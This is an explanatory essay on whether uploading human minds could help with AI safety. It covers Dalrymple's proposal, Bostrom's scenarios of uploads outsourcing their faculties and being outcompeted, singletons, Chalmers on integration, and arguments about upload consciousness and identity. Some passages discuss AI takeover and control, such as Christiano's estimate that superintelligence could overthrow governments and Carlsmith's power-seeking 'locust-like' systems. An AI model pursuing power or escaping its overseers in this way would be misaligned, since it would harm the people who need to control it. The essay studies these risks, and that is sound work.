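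AI models are also close to the maximum score on tests of mathematical ability. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, up from a best score of about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. An upload of an excellent mathematician would have gone from well ahead of most AI models to behind them within the year, even with no loss of ability.

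These successes are in fields where a computer can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about safety research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel nevertheless expects AI to make similar progress in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

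*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AI will rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They also disagree about how well such AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. These questions affect the case for uploads, because if AI can be trusted, nobody needs a human substitute for it.

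A good upload would be able to learn on the job, which current AI does poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that it is nowhere near as capable as Patel claims. Patel agrees that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. People can become much more useful over their first six months on a project. An upload that kept this ability might be worth many AI agents on long projects, but Dalrymple expects early uploads to lack it.

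### Whether uploads would come too late

The memo quotes Schons's optimistic estimate that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Even Erdil's median date for full automation is several years earlier than Schons's optimistic estimate.

AI companies would also use the chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that about a third of the year's new computing capacity was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

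Supporters could reply that the plan makes sense during a pause in AI development, which some prominent researchers want. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He would halt progress on the leading companies' algorithms until security and safety methods are ready.

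The memo agrees that a worldwide pause is the best case for uploading and calculates how much early investment would help. Suppose the first uploads take twelve months to create once human-level AI exists, and the pause is equally likely to collapse in any month and lasts twelve months on average. The pause then has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting until the uploads arrive. Spending $100 million on emulation in advance might bring the uploads forward by a third of a month, which raises that chance by less than one percentage point. Living researchers could use the whole pause.

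*Digital people could make AI safer* accepts that digital people have only a small chance of arriving before powerful AI, but suggests that neuroscience research on uploading could lead to fast connections between brains and computers much earlier, and that these might help with safety. The prospect of augmented humans would then be a reason to fund the research, even if uploads never arrive.

### Whether the research would speed up AI

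Some critics think that trying to build uploads would do harm. Researchers have to understand many parts of the brain before they can emulate all of it, and AI companies could use each discovery straight away. If neuroscientists discovered how synapses learn before they could scan a whole brain, an AI company could build the learning rules into a new kind of model. On this view, the project makes things worse at every stage until the last, and it will probably stop before then. It would also be hard to keep secret, because scanning one brain in a year would require 1,500 to 4,000 workers by the memo's estimate.

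The memo itself estimates that the harm would be small. It lists twenty major advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience directly contributed to the origin of only two: the basic idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It calculates that $100 million of emulation research would make powerful AI arrive about a day sooner.

Critics answer that neuroscience has given AI little because neuroscientists have so far understood little, and that a nearly finished emulation would offer much more. A historical average cannot show whether they are right. The memo does consider the possibility that neuroscience produces a discovery AI researchers would otherwise miss. If such a discovery had a 20 per cent chance of happening each decade and saved five years, neuroscience as a whole would speed up AI by about 10 per cent, a figure the memo considers generous.

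Another reply is to choose the research carefully. Mapping the wiring behind drives such as compassion might help people design kinder AI, and it would reveal less about how the cortex learns. But an upload can't do new research without the cortex's learning rules, so the safer programme leads to forgetful uploads, which are the least useful kind. The host of the 2023 discussion raised the possibility that powerful AI might already be too close for the objection to matter. AI's progress since then makes this more plausible, though it also makes the uploads less likely to arrive in time.

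### Whom to upload first

An upload that could copy itself easily would give one person's judgement and ambitions enormous influence. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare the choice of that person to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have". They reject a popular vote and take the selection of the first astronauts as their model.

The research team would advertise worldwide for volunteers between 21 and 65 and exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. Team members and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressured to. The tests would favour people who are content, generous and good at finding new problems, since software can already help with solving them. The finalists would then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that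 the researchers could observe their behaviour and the finalists could change their minds.

Such a process might remove obviously bad candidates, but it could not show how someone would handle power that nobody has ever had. Being kind to housemates while under observation is a much easier test. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that the others could restrain one who went rogue. That would work better with different people than with copies of one person, who might all go wrong in the same way.

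The selection rules, which include lifelong support for the volunteers, also assume that they survive. If scanning destroys the brain, a healthy researcher of 35 would have to agree to die. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan expected anyone who accepted this to be very unusual and possibly a dangerous fanatic. Others pointed to early mountaineers and to people with terminal cancer, who would have little to lose. But terminal illness might affect the brain, and few dying people are experts in AI safety. Jeffrey Brown II warns in the McGovern Institute's article that people could hurt themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them.

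While hardware remains expensive, the first upload would have less power than whoever owns its computers. It could not easily escape from a cluster of 20,000 chips, and the owner could pause it, copy it or restore an earlier version if it refused an order. Rules for the company or government in charge would therefore be needed as well as a careful choice of volunteer. A team whose members watched one another would offer some protection against both a bad upload and a bad owner, but each additional member would cost $350 million a year.

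## Bostrom's uploads that replace their own faculties with bought software

An upload who is worse than specialised software at some mental task can pay to have the software do it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the essay Hughes recommended, Bostrom (2004) asks what would happen if uploads kept doing this. They might keep up with their competitors but, after enough purchases, have nothing left that resembles a human mind. Bostrom raises this as a possibility, not a prediction, to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced consciousness and culture, will go on producing things people value.

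### From rented arithmetic to rented decisions

Bostrom imagines that some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of a mind, which he calls modules, and to connect them to modules from other minds. Uploads might then begin what Bostrom calls outsourcing. An upload who rarely does accounts might rent time on an arithmetic module instead of keeping her own skill. Later she might hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine her goals, manage her money and make the decisions in her personal life.

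Some uploads would prefer to keep their faculties. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, a harmless hobby today but one that would be hard to afford at subsistence wages. Suppose an upload has ten faculties, each costing $1,000 a year to run, and a shared module could replace any one of them for $100 a year. An upload who keeps all ten costs $10,000 a year, about 10 per cent more than a rival who rents only arithmetic and costs $9,100. Once her rivals have outsourced everything, they cost $1,000 each, and an upload who has kept a single faculty costs $1,900, or 90 per cent more. Keeping a faculty therefore becomes harder to afford as rivals outsource more, and the last ones she keeps may be those she cares about most.

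An upload could stop being a person without ever choosing to, because each purchase looks like a sensible saving. The resulting economy might contain single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds as complex as ours with a completely different design. Bostrom worries that none of them might be conscious, in which case the society could be enormously rich with "nobody there to benefit from it". He would not mind that they ran on silicon, but he compares such structures to companies, which most people value only for the sake of the humans involved. The successors of human minds might own all the wealth and settle the galaxy with no digitised humans among them.

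### Whether a mind comes apart into modules

The scenario requires modules that work with many different minds. Bostrom expects economic pressure to produce them, since a module that follows a common standard has more potential customers. Where several standards compete, some modules could specialise in translating between them.

Neuroscience also offers some support. Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that most areas of the cerebral cortex use variations of one basic algorithm. When experimenters connected the auditory cortex of young animals to the eyes instead of the ears, it developed visual representations. If the cortex is this uniform, engineers might not need a separate kind of connection for every faculty. People might learn a standard interface once, as they learn a language, and then be able to link their minds with those of strangers straight away.

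Bought faculties may be hard to fit into an upload's mind, because each area of the cortex learns from experience what its neighbours' signals mean. A language module taken from one person's brain would be adapted to that person's signals. Sotala and Valpola think a brain would need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the same executive module. If so, standardisation could be almost unworkable, and the most efficient bundle of faculties might be about as large as a human mind.

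Purpose-built AI makes the first steps of outsourcing much easier, because an upload could give a language model instructions in ordinary English. But outsourcing saves computing only if the upload also stops running the faculty it has replaced, which requires knowing which neurons it can do without. If the brain is as tangled as Salamon describes, that could be very hard to work out, and an upload that outsources many tasks might still have to run its whole brain.

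If a human mind works only as a whole, employers can't replace its faculties one by one. An upload could still lose its job, though, because employers will compare it with a complete AI and keep whichever is cheaper.

Bostrom also assumes that human-type minds are not the most efficient kind. He argues that they may be the best design only under the limits of biological neurons. Software can copy modules at will, send far more data between parts of different minds, and use designs that neurons cannot implement. In 2004 this argument was more a reason for doubt than evidence. The case is stronger now that language models do so much skilled work without copying the brain's wiring.

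### Why competition would become so severe

The third premise, unrestrained competition, seems to conflict with modern life. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and almost nobody does. Bostrom explains that human desires evolved under older conditions and have not caught up with birth control. They could catch up eventually. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes contraception, grew quickly because their women had nine children on average.

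Incomes have risen since the Industrial Revolution because economies have grown faster than populations, which is possible only while people reproduce slowly. Uploads could double their numbers in days. A government that guaranteed each new copy an income would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would not solve the problem, because even if settlers travelled in all directions at the speed of light, the rate at which they reached new resources would grow only with the square of the time elapsed. Between the tenth year and the twentieth, that rate would quadruple, while a population that doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold.

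One group would be enough to start such a race. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that even those with no interest in reproducing would have to compete for resources with a lineage that kept growing. He does not expect the competition to be entirely hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour loyalty or even benevolence. How much humanity would lose therefore depends on which human traits help those who have them to spread. Millidge observes in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that people who raise this worry usually simply assume that human values do not help in this way.

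Kaj Sotala is more pessimistic. His 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, which cites Bostrom's outsourcers, describes an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

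Sotala thinks human nature also depends on constraints that technology will remove. People cannot yet copy the best workers, reprogram their own desires or hand over all their thinking to machines. Once they can, those who discard the most of their human nature may outcompete the rest. The analogy with Spiegelman's dish is imperfect because only copying speed mattered in the dish, while an economy also pays for useful work, which may require a complicated mind. Selection would still remove whatever cost more to run than it earned, but much more might survive than the 220 units left in the dish.

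### Merging separate minds

Individual minds might also disappear by joining together. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, the patient seems to end up with two separate minds. Sotala and Valpola propose the reverse, joining two people's minds by connecting their brains. This would take millions of artificial connections between biological brains, but if two uploads, Albert and Bob, ran on the same computer, linking a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's might be no different from linking two neurons in Albert's.

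If an economist and a physicist merged, they could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have thought to ask the other about. Merging could also solve a problem of trust. Two minds with different aims could agree to pursue both, and neither could betray the other once they had merged. Someone devoted to Finland's economic interests might merge more readily with someone devoted to Sweden's than with someone devoted to Uganda's, since helping Finland often helps Sweden too.

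Even a slight advantage might make merging common. Sotala and Valpola calculate that if the best worker in a field were a tenth of a per cent better than the next best, and employers copied only the best, its copies could outnumber the next best by a factor of millions. If minds that cared little about their separate identity worked slightly better, they could soon make up most of the population. In an extreme case, everyone would share nearly all their memories and differ only in their ultimate goals. It would then make more sense to ask how many resources served each goal than how many belonged to each person.

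Some obstacles might prevent minds from merging fully. Two communists could discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. People also have secrets, including other people's, and an enemy could design a flawed mind to sabotage any group that accepted it. Copying a single skill would be less risky, if engineers could do it without also copying values.

Merging can combine people with different knowledge, unlike Shulman's superorganisms, whose members start as copies of one another. This might help digitised humans catch up with AI, but a language model already has this advantage, since it holds economics and physics in one network. Merged uploads would also make it harder to count people or votes. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo describes work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs on how connected minds might challenge moral ideas that treat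 each individual separately.

### Conscious minds that do nothing but work

In Bostrom's second scenario, the uploads remain conscious, but competition removes everything they once did for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, falling in love and raising children. They might be left with repetitive work on "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom doubts that play, art and humour would survive among uploads just because they impress others. A peacock's tail is useful to him partly because only a healthy bird can grow one, and human art and humour may have spread for similar reasons. But many such displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. If auditors could inspect a mind directly, they would also have better evidence of its abilities than a poem provides. And some displays are mere waste. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest,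 for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Bostrom returned to both scenarios in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he left open whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Selection would favour people who like work, and emulations would be free of some of today's causes of misery, such as injury. But nobody knows whether happiness makes minds more productive.

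In the group's discussion, Hanson argued that poor emulations would not be hungry, cold or sick unless they wanted to be, and could live in surroundings that are luxurious by our standards. Another participant replied that competition would also eliminate any comfort that distracted from work. The group's summary includes Hanson's advice to consider such a future from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. He observes that foragers often despised farmers' lives, and farmers have despised industrial ones. This is a reasonable answer to the second scenario, provided that the workers find their lives worth living, but it does not help with the first, where there may be no residents with a point of view.

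### Dying out and shrinking

Bostrom calls minds that stay conscious and keep their human interests "eudaemonic", after a Greek word for flourishing. They could be outcompeted in two senses. They could die out as their rivals gradually acquire everything they own. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their shares of the population and its wealth keep shrinking.

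Like the biological owners in Hanson's economy, a group can shrink in this second sense while growing richer all the time. Suppose that human-like minds begin with 99 per cent of all wealth and outsourcers with 1 per cent. Both earn 5 per cent a year, but the human-like minds spend a fifth of their return on friendship, music and other pleasures, so their wealth grows at 4 per cent. With continuous growth, the outsourcers catch up after *t* years, when

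0.99 × e^(0.04*t*) = 0.01 × e^(0.05*t*).

Dividing both sides by 0.01 × e^(0.04*t*) gives e^(0.01*t*) = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 years. By then the human-like minds are roughly 96 million times richer than when they started. After another 460 years, they hold 1 per cent of the total.

Only the difference between the growth rates affects the date. If that difference were a tenth of a percentage point, overtaking would take 4,600 years. If instead everything happened a hundred times faster, as it might in an economy of fast uploads, overtaking would take less than five years.

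Bostrom considers even this gentler outcome a disaster, because the outsourcers would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about how well existing people live might disagree, since everyone in the example ends up extremely rich.

Patience might prevent the decline. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that a group could compete as hard as its rivals for a while and pursue its own values once it was safe. In the example, human-like minds that reinvested their whole return would keep their 99 per cent. Paul Christiano has similarly argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, so selection need not favour selfishness. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises of Christiano's argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. A further difficulty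 in this case is that people who gave up music and friendship for centuries to compete might no longer want them once they were safe.

### Why owners who value being human might not be enough

People who want to keep their minds human can spend their own money on it, and markets usually supply what people will pay for. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail.

First, property rights may not protect human-like minds. Powerful outsourcers could rob them or persuade governments to pass laws that favoured outsourcers. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what human-like minds already owned, and more efficient settlers would probably reach the unclaimed resources of space first.

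Second, the owners' values may change. If 1 per cent of human-like minds became outsourcers in each generation, none changed back, and the group did not otherwise grow, half of it would have become outsourcers after 69 generations. Bostrom suggests that uploads could guard against this with safety pacts. Before modifying her mind, an upload would give trusted friends, or a copy of herself, the power to reverse the change if her earlier self would have disapproved.

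Third, everyone who wants human-like minds to survive benefits if they do, whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people each value this survival at $1,000, and securing it would cost $100 million. Together they value it at ten times the cost. But one person's share of $100 would make almost no difference to the result, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

Spending by human owners might not keep the economy serving human purposes either. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines one company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand indefinitely without any human wanting more of either product. He admits that real economies are vastly more complicated, but the example shows that a chain of sales need not end with a human consumer.

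### Preventing outsourcers, or taxing them

The most direct remedy would be to stop such minds from arising. Uploads could easily prevent copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But new modules, education and ordinary experience can all change someone in unforeseen ways, and to rule out such changes, a society might have to ban experiments and stop developing. Some people alive today would also happily outsource their faculties or give up leisure for an advantage, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them. He concludes that prevention can only supplement other measures, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

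Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards. A complete ban on outsourcing would be wasteful, since many tasks are best done that way, but a tax would be more selective. If the government charged $600 a year for each rented module, uploads would still rent the one in the earlier example, which saved $900 a year. They would keep the faculties where renting saved less than $600, and the tax revenue could pay them to do so. Human-like minds would not have to win in every part of the economy. They might even benefit from unconscious machines, if the machines increased total wealth enough.

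A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* proposed instead to treat all copies of a person as one citizen. Each family of copies would receive a fixed number of votes and a fixed share of the economy as income, so anyone who made too many copies would impoverish only their own family. But most individuals might then belong to the large, poor families. Others objected that efficient families could still take resources from less efficient ones unless some authority could stop them.

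Bostrom's taxes, like a minimum wage for uploads, would have to apply everywhere, because a country without them would grow faster. Otherwise, selection would act on countries instead of individuals. A government that expected this might drop the policy before its country fell behind.

### Binding alliances and a singleton

Human-like minds might survive even an open conflict over resources. Bostrom doubts that they would all be on one side, since rival coalitions containing both human-like and other minds would compete for members. Advanced minds might also be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance by letting their partners inspect their minds and control their motives. Human-like minds that had bargained well with the eventual winners could then be safe forever. But a war would be destructive and might leave few survivors.

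Permanent commitments depend on reliable inspection, which is difficult even for a short program and would be harder for a mind, where there are far more places to hide a trick. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that asked programmers to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest to expert judges but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons that it had kept.

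Bostrom thinks that societies could reach the same peace with fewer resources by creating a singleton directly. With no outside competitors, it could tax efficient minds and support less efficient ones. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Such a singleton would let human-like minds fall behind AI in capability without being replaced.

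A singleton might also go badly wrong. Bostrom warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's point that a world dictatorship would have no freer country to be compared with, and that its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson sees a risk of decay even without tyranny. In *On Evolved Values*, he writes that only a strong government over the whole civilisation could stop evolution, but that it might slowly rot and would work only until it met aliens who had kept evolving. Sotala expects all such attempts to fail.

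Assadi sees two alternatives to a world government. Independent powers might coordinate closely enough to restrain competition, or defence might become so much easier than attack that weaker groups could ignore their rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had this latter protection until ships could reach them, while farmers displaced most hunter-gatherers elsewhere. If competition will decide the future whenever all three safeguards are missing, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are missing. If, for example, there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 70 per cent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence is then too weak, the chance that all three are missing is 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone would have to be very confident about at least one safeguard to dismiss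 the danger.

### Bostrom's later work and the turn to AI

In 2004 Bostrom considered prevention a minor aid, but he has since joined Shulman in recommending both planning which kinds of digital minds to create and reforming moral norms and institutions. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom 2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well. Human labour becomes obsolete, and the difficulty is finding a purpose when nobody needs anyone's efforts. Schwitzgebel doubts that such a world would last, because a single lineage that reproduced without limit would bring back scarcity and competition. The two books describe what might happen with and without the control over evolution that Bostrom called for in 2004.

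Others now apply the argument to AI. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition even if engineers learn to give AI whatever values they choose. Carlsmith worries about "locust-like" systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake, and that any concern for beauty or suffering might be a handicap in competing with them. One commenter estimated that leaving such systems entirely unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. The estimate is that low largely because the commenter thinks defence may well be easier than attack in space. If attack turns out to be easier, neither biological nor digitised human-like minds could rely on distance to protect them.

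## Chalmers's case for humans becoming superintelligent themselves

Most of Bostrom's remedies would protect human-like minds that had already fallen behind, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers would prefer people not to fall behind. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) imagines machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He sees four possible outcomes for people once such machines exist: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

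Under isolation, people would have little or no contact with the machines, and might live in a virtual world of their own. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people would share a world with machines far superior to them, much as the biological owners in Hanson's economy do with faster emulations. Chalmers doubts that this would work when the machines think so much faster. He also fears that it would make human lives much less significant, even if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. The remaining option is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

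Chalmers argues by elimination, so anyone content with one of the other options need not accept his conclusion. People inferior to AI might still have excellent health, very long lives and the use of every discovery it makes. Children likewise live happily among adults who know far more than they do. Chalmers's wish to be the machines' equal rests on a judgement about what makes life significant, and plenty of people would not share it.

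### Why integration means giving up the brain

People could integrate by enhancing their living brains, perhaps starting with implants, or by emulating their brains and then enhancing the emulations. Chalmers expects either route to end without any biological brain. Under Amdahl's law, any remaining biological part would limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of someone's thinking still had to pass through neurons, they could never think more than ten times as fast as before, however fast the rest ran, and if a hundredth did, the limit would be a hundred times.

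Removing the neurons would not be enough to keep pace with AI, because an unedited upload still could not adopt better algorithms. It would have to keep changing how it thinks, possibly until it had what Chalmers calls "a wholly different cognitive architecture".

Chalmers hoped that AI based on human minds would come first. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see any human-level AI within three decades, which now looks much too cautious. But his argument doesn't require human-based AI to come first. Enhancement could follow AI if designers made AI value enhancing people, or if the owners of an obedient AI told it to do so. Integration could therefore still happen after powerful AI arrives, whereas Dalrymple's plan to upload safety researchers works only if the uploads arrive before it.

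People who integrated this way would depend on whoever paid for it. AI could do their work more cheaply, so nobody would need to enhance them, and they would have only as much computing power as AI or its owners allowed. A single upgrade would not be enough to keep pace, because AI would go on improving.

### Koene's argument from competition

Chalmers wants people to integrate so that their lives remain significant. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, thinks their survival may depend on it. He starts from the claim that natural selection acts on everything, including minds. Wherever intelligent beings dominate, he expects those that can adapt their abilities and needs to many environments to occupy the largest share of space and time. Human minds evolved to spread genes in a single environment, the Earth's biosphere.

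Koene thinks people care more about continuing their own ways of thinking than their DNA, which gives them a reason to free their minds from dependence on one substrate, the physical material in which a mind runs. A mind in software could move to a better computer whenever one appeared. Koene counts six possible routes to substrate independence and considers emulation the most conservative, because it copies operations that already work.

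The argument gives people a good reason not to rely on biology forever, but it does not show that uploads would outcompete AI. Purpose-built AI already does not depend on biology, so an upload would only match it. Selection would also continue after uploading, and Sotala's worry about human nature would apply to uploads.

Koene himself warns that "most modifications could endanger survival". A mind that can rewrite its own rewards might lose its reasons for doing anything, and then become completely passive, kill itself, or lose out to rivals with a strong drive to survive. He hopes that full access to an emulation's workings would let people make small, tentative changes and find out which are safe. His fear may be exaggerated. Similar reasoning led him to suggest that truly general superintelligent AI might be impossible, which is hard to believe given AI's progress since then.

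### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload might match AI in every ability and still have no experiences, in which case nobody would enjoy the advance. Chalmers admits that there is no "consciousness meter", so he argues from a thought experiment in which engineers replace the neurons of a man called Dave, one at a time, with artificial devices.

Each device responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaced did. The neighbouring neurons therefore receive the same signals as before, and Dave behaves as he would have without the operation. If he said at the start that he was conscious, he still says so. By the end he has no biological neurons left, and his consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.

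Suppose Dave's experience vanished when the engineers replaced one component. They could have replaced that component in ten smaller steps, and we could then ask whether his experience vanished at just one of them. Dividing the steps further would show either that the loss was gradual or that all of Dave's experience depended on one neuron or even a part of one. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

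If Dave's consciousness faded, he would at some stage see only in black and white, or hear sounds but see nothing. Yet he would describe the colours of a sunset and believe what he said. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious person who reasons normally could be so wrong about their own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage do insist that they can see, but unlike Dave, they bump into furniture.

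The remaining possibility is that Dave stays fully conscious. Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. An emulation with the same organisation as Dave's brain would then be conscious too.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher with a background in biology, rejects the step from brains to computers. According to a review published by the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, his main premise is that simulating a process does not reproduce everything it does. For example, a computer model of photosynthesis does not make food from sunlight. Chalmers accepts that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

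Pigliucci also questions whether engineers could build the devices in the thought experiment. Neurons grow, form synapses and respond to chemicals, and he thinks only experiments can show whether silicon could do all of this. The reviewer agrees that nobody knows which parts of the brain's machinery an upload would need. Chalmers assumes perfect replacements, so little follows from his argument about a rough copy.

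Some experimental evidence favours theories that tie consciousness to biology. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) describes a test in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Afterwards they can name only three or four of the twelve. But if the experimenter picks any one row after the letters have disappeared, they can name three or four letters from that row. They seem to have seen all twelve letters but can report only a few.

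The philosopher Ned Block concludes that people experience more than their minds can use. If he is right, consciousness is more than the availability of information for reasoning and speech, contrary to one leading theory, and a program that made information available in this way might not be conscious. Other researchers interpret the test differently, and even Block's interpretation does not show that whatever else consciousness requires must be biological.

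### Feelings that a wiring diagram leaves out

Mandelbaum's own objection would matter even to someone who cared only about an upload's abilities. His main premise is that much of what people feel and want depends on brain chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons behave, and in the worm *C. elegans* such chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. A drug can make someone sleepy or excited, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

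An upload built from the wiring alone might therefore have no feelings, and Mandelbaum doubts that a mind without feelings could want anything. With no desires, it would have no reason to act. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action. Such an upload could calculate, but nobody would know how to motivate it. Even if the upload did work, an energetic person might wake up as what Mandelbaum calls a "sickly sloth".

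This is a convincing objection to copying only the wiring, but more careful proposals, such as Dalrymple's, would copy more. Mandelbaum replies that each finer level of detail puts uploading further off. People who expect superintelligent AI to do the work might see this as only a delay. But if consciousness requires actual brain chemistry, a simulation won't be conscious however detailed it is.

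### Whether the upload would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. Wang presents this as a paradox in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*. If the upload is not conscious, there is no point in continuing as one, and if it is, the consciousness belongs to the upload and no longer to "me". Whether that last claim is true depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and Chalmers finds good arguments on both sides.

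Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts an emulation, DigiDave. Most people would say that the biological man, BioDave, is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. Now suppose the scan destroys the brain. DigiDave is exactly as before, so if he was only a copy when BioDave lived, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could turn him into Dave. Dave therefore seems to have died. Pigliucci accepts this argument and regards destructive uploading as suicide.

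Gradual replacement suggests that a person could survive uploading. Suppose engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month, and he remains conscious during every operation. After one month he is surely still Dave, and replacing another 1 per cent never seems enough to make him a different person. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely artificial. The engineers could do the same work in hours or minutes, and it is not obvious why the faster pace would kill him. In the limiting case they replace everything at once, which looks very much like destructive uploading.

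At least one of these arguments must contain a mistake. Someone who believes in survival can say that a harmless scan splits Dave in two and he survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. Someone who doesn't can say that the intermediate stages keep Dave alive, and that instant replacement has none. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement.

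Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that people would survive either. Their main premise is that an object cannot get from one place to another without passing through the places between. A destructive upload could take someone from Australia to the United States without passing through anywhere between them. Chalmers replies that some objects do move like this. For example, Yale University could have moved to New Haven as soon as somebody issued a decree, without passing through the towns on the way.

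Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same flaw, because there must be a moment when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers says they have misunderstood the procedure. Dave's brain goes from fully biological to 99 per cent biological, then 98 per cent, and the artificial parts work with the remaining neurons throughout, so no new mind begins. This is a good answer for gradual uploading, but it does not help someone whose scanned brain is stored for a year before anyone runs it.

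Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a book, and not a particular thing, like one printed copy. If minds are abstract objects, a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies, and Hanson's lawyer and her 5,000 copies would all have an equal claim to be her.

### Why the speed of replacement might matter

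In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends trusting slow replacement and fearing fast replacement, a distinction that may seem arbitrary, by comparing brains with ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a mechanic throws away every part and builds the same model from new ones in a day, the owner has a different car.

Weber argues that an object lasts only if its earlier state mostly causes its later state. New parts need time to become part of the object. Suppose an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three days to become established. If someone replaces one part a day, on the tenth day three parts are still new, and the other 97 mostly determine what happens next. At five parts a day, 85 are established, and at ten a day, 70. Replacing all 100 at once leaves none established. On this view, a brain that slowly becomes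 artificial remains the same brain, while a destructive scan ends one brain and starts another.

Weber responds to Wiley and Koene, who think people survive both kinds of uploading or neither. They imagine a series of cases that begins with replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which takes nearly three years, and ends with replacing all of them at once. If Dave survives the slowest case but not the fastest, there must be either an exact speed at which he starts to die or a range in which he partly survives. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap.

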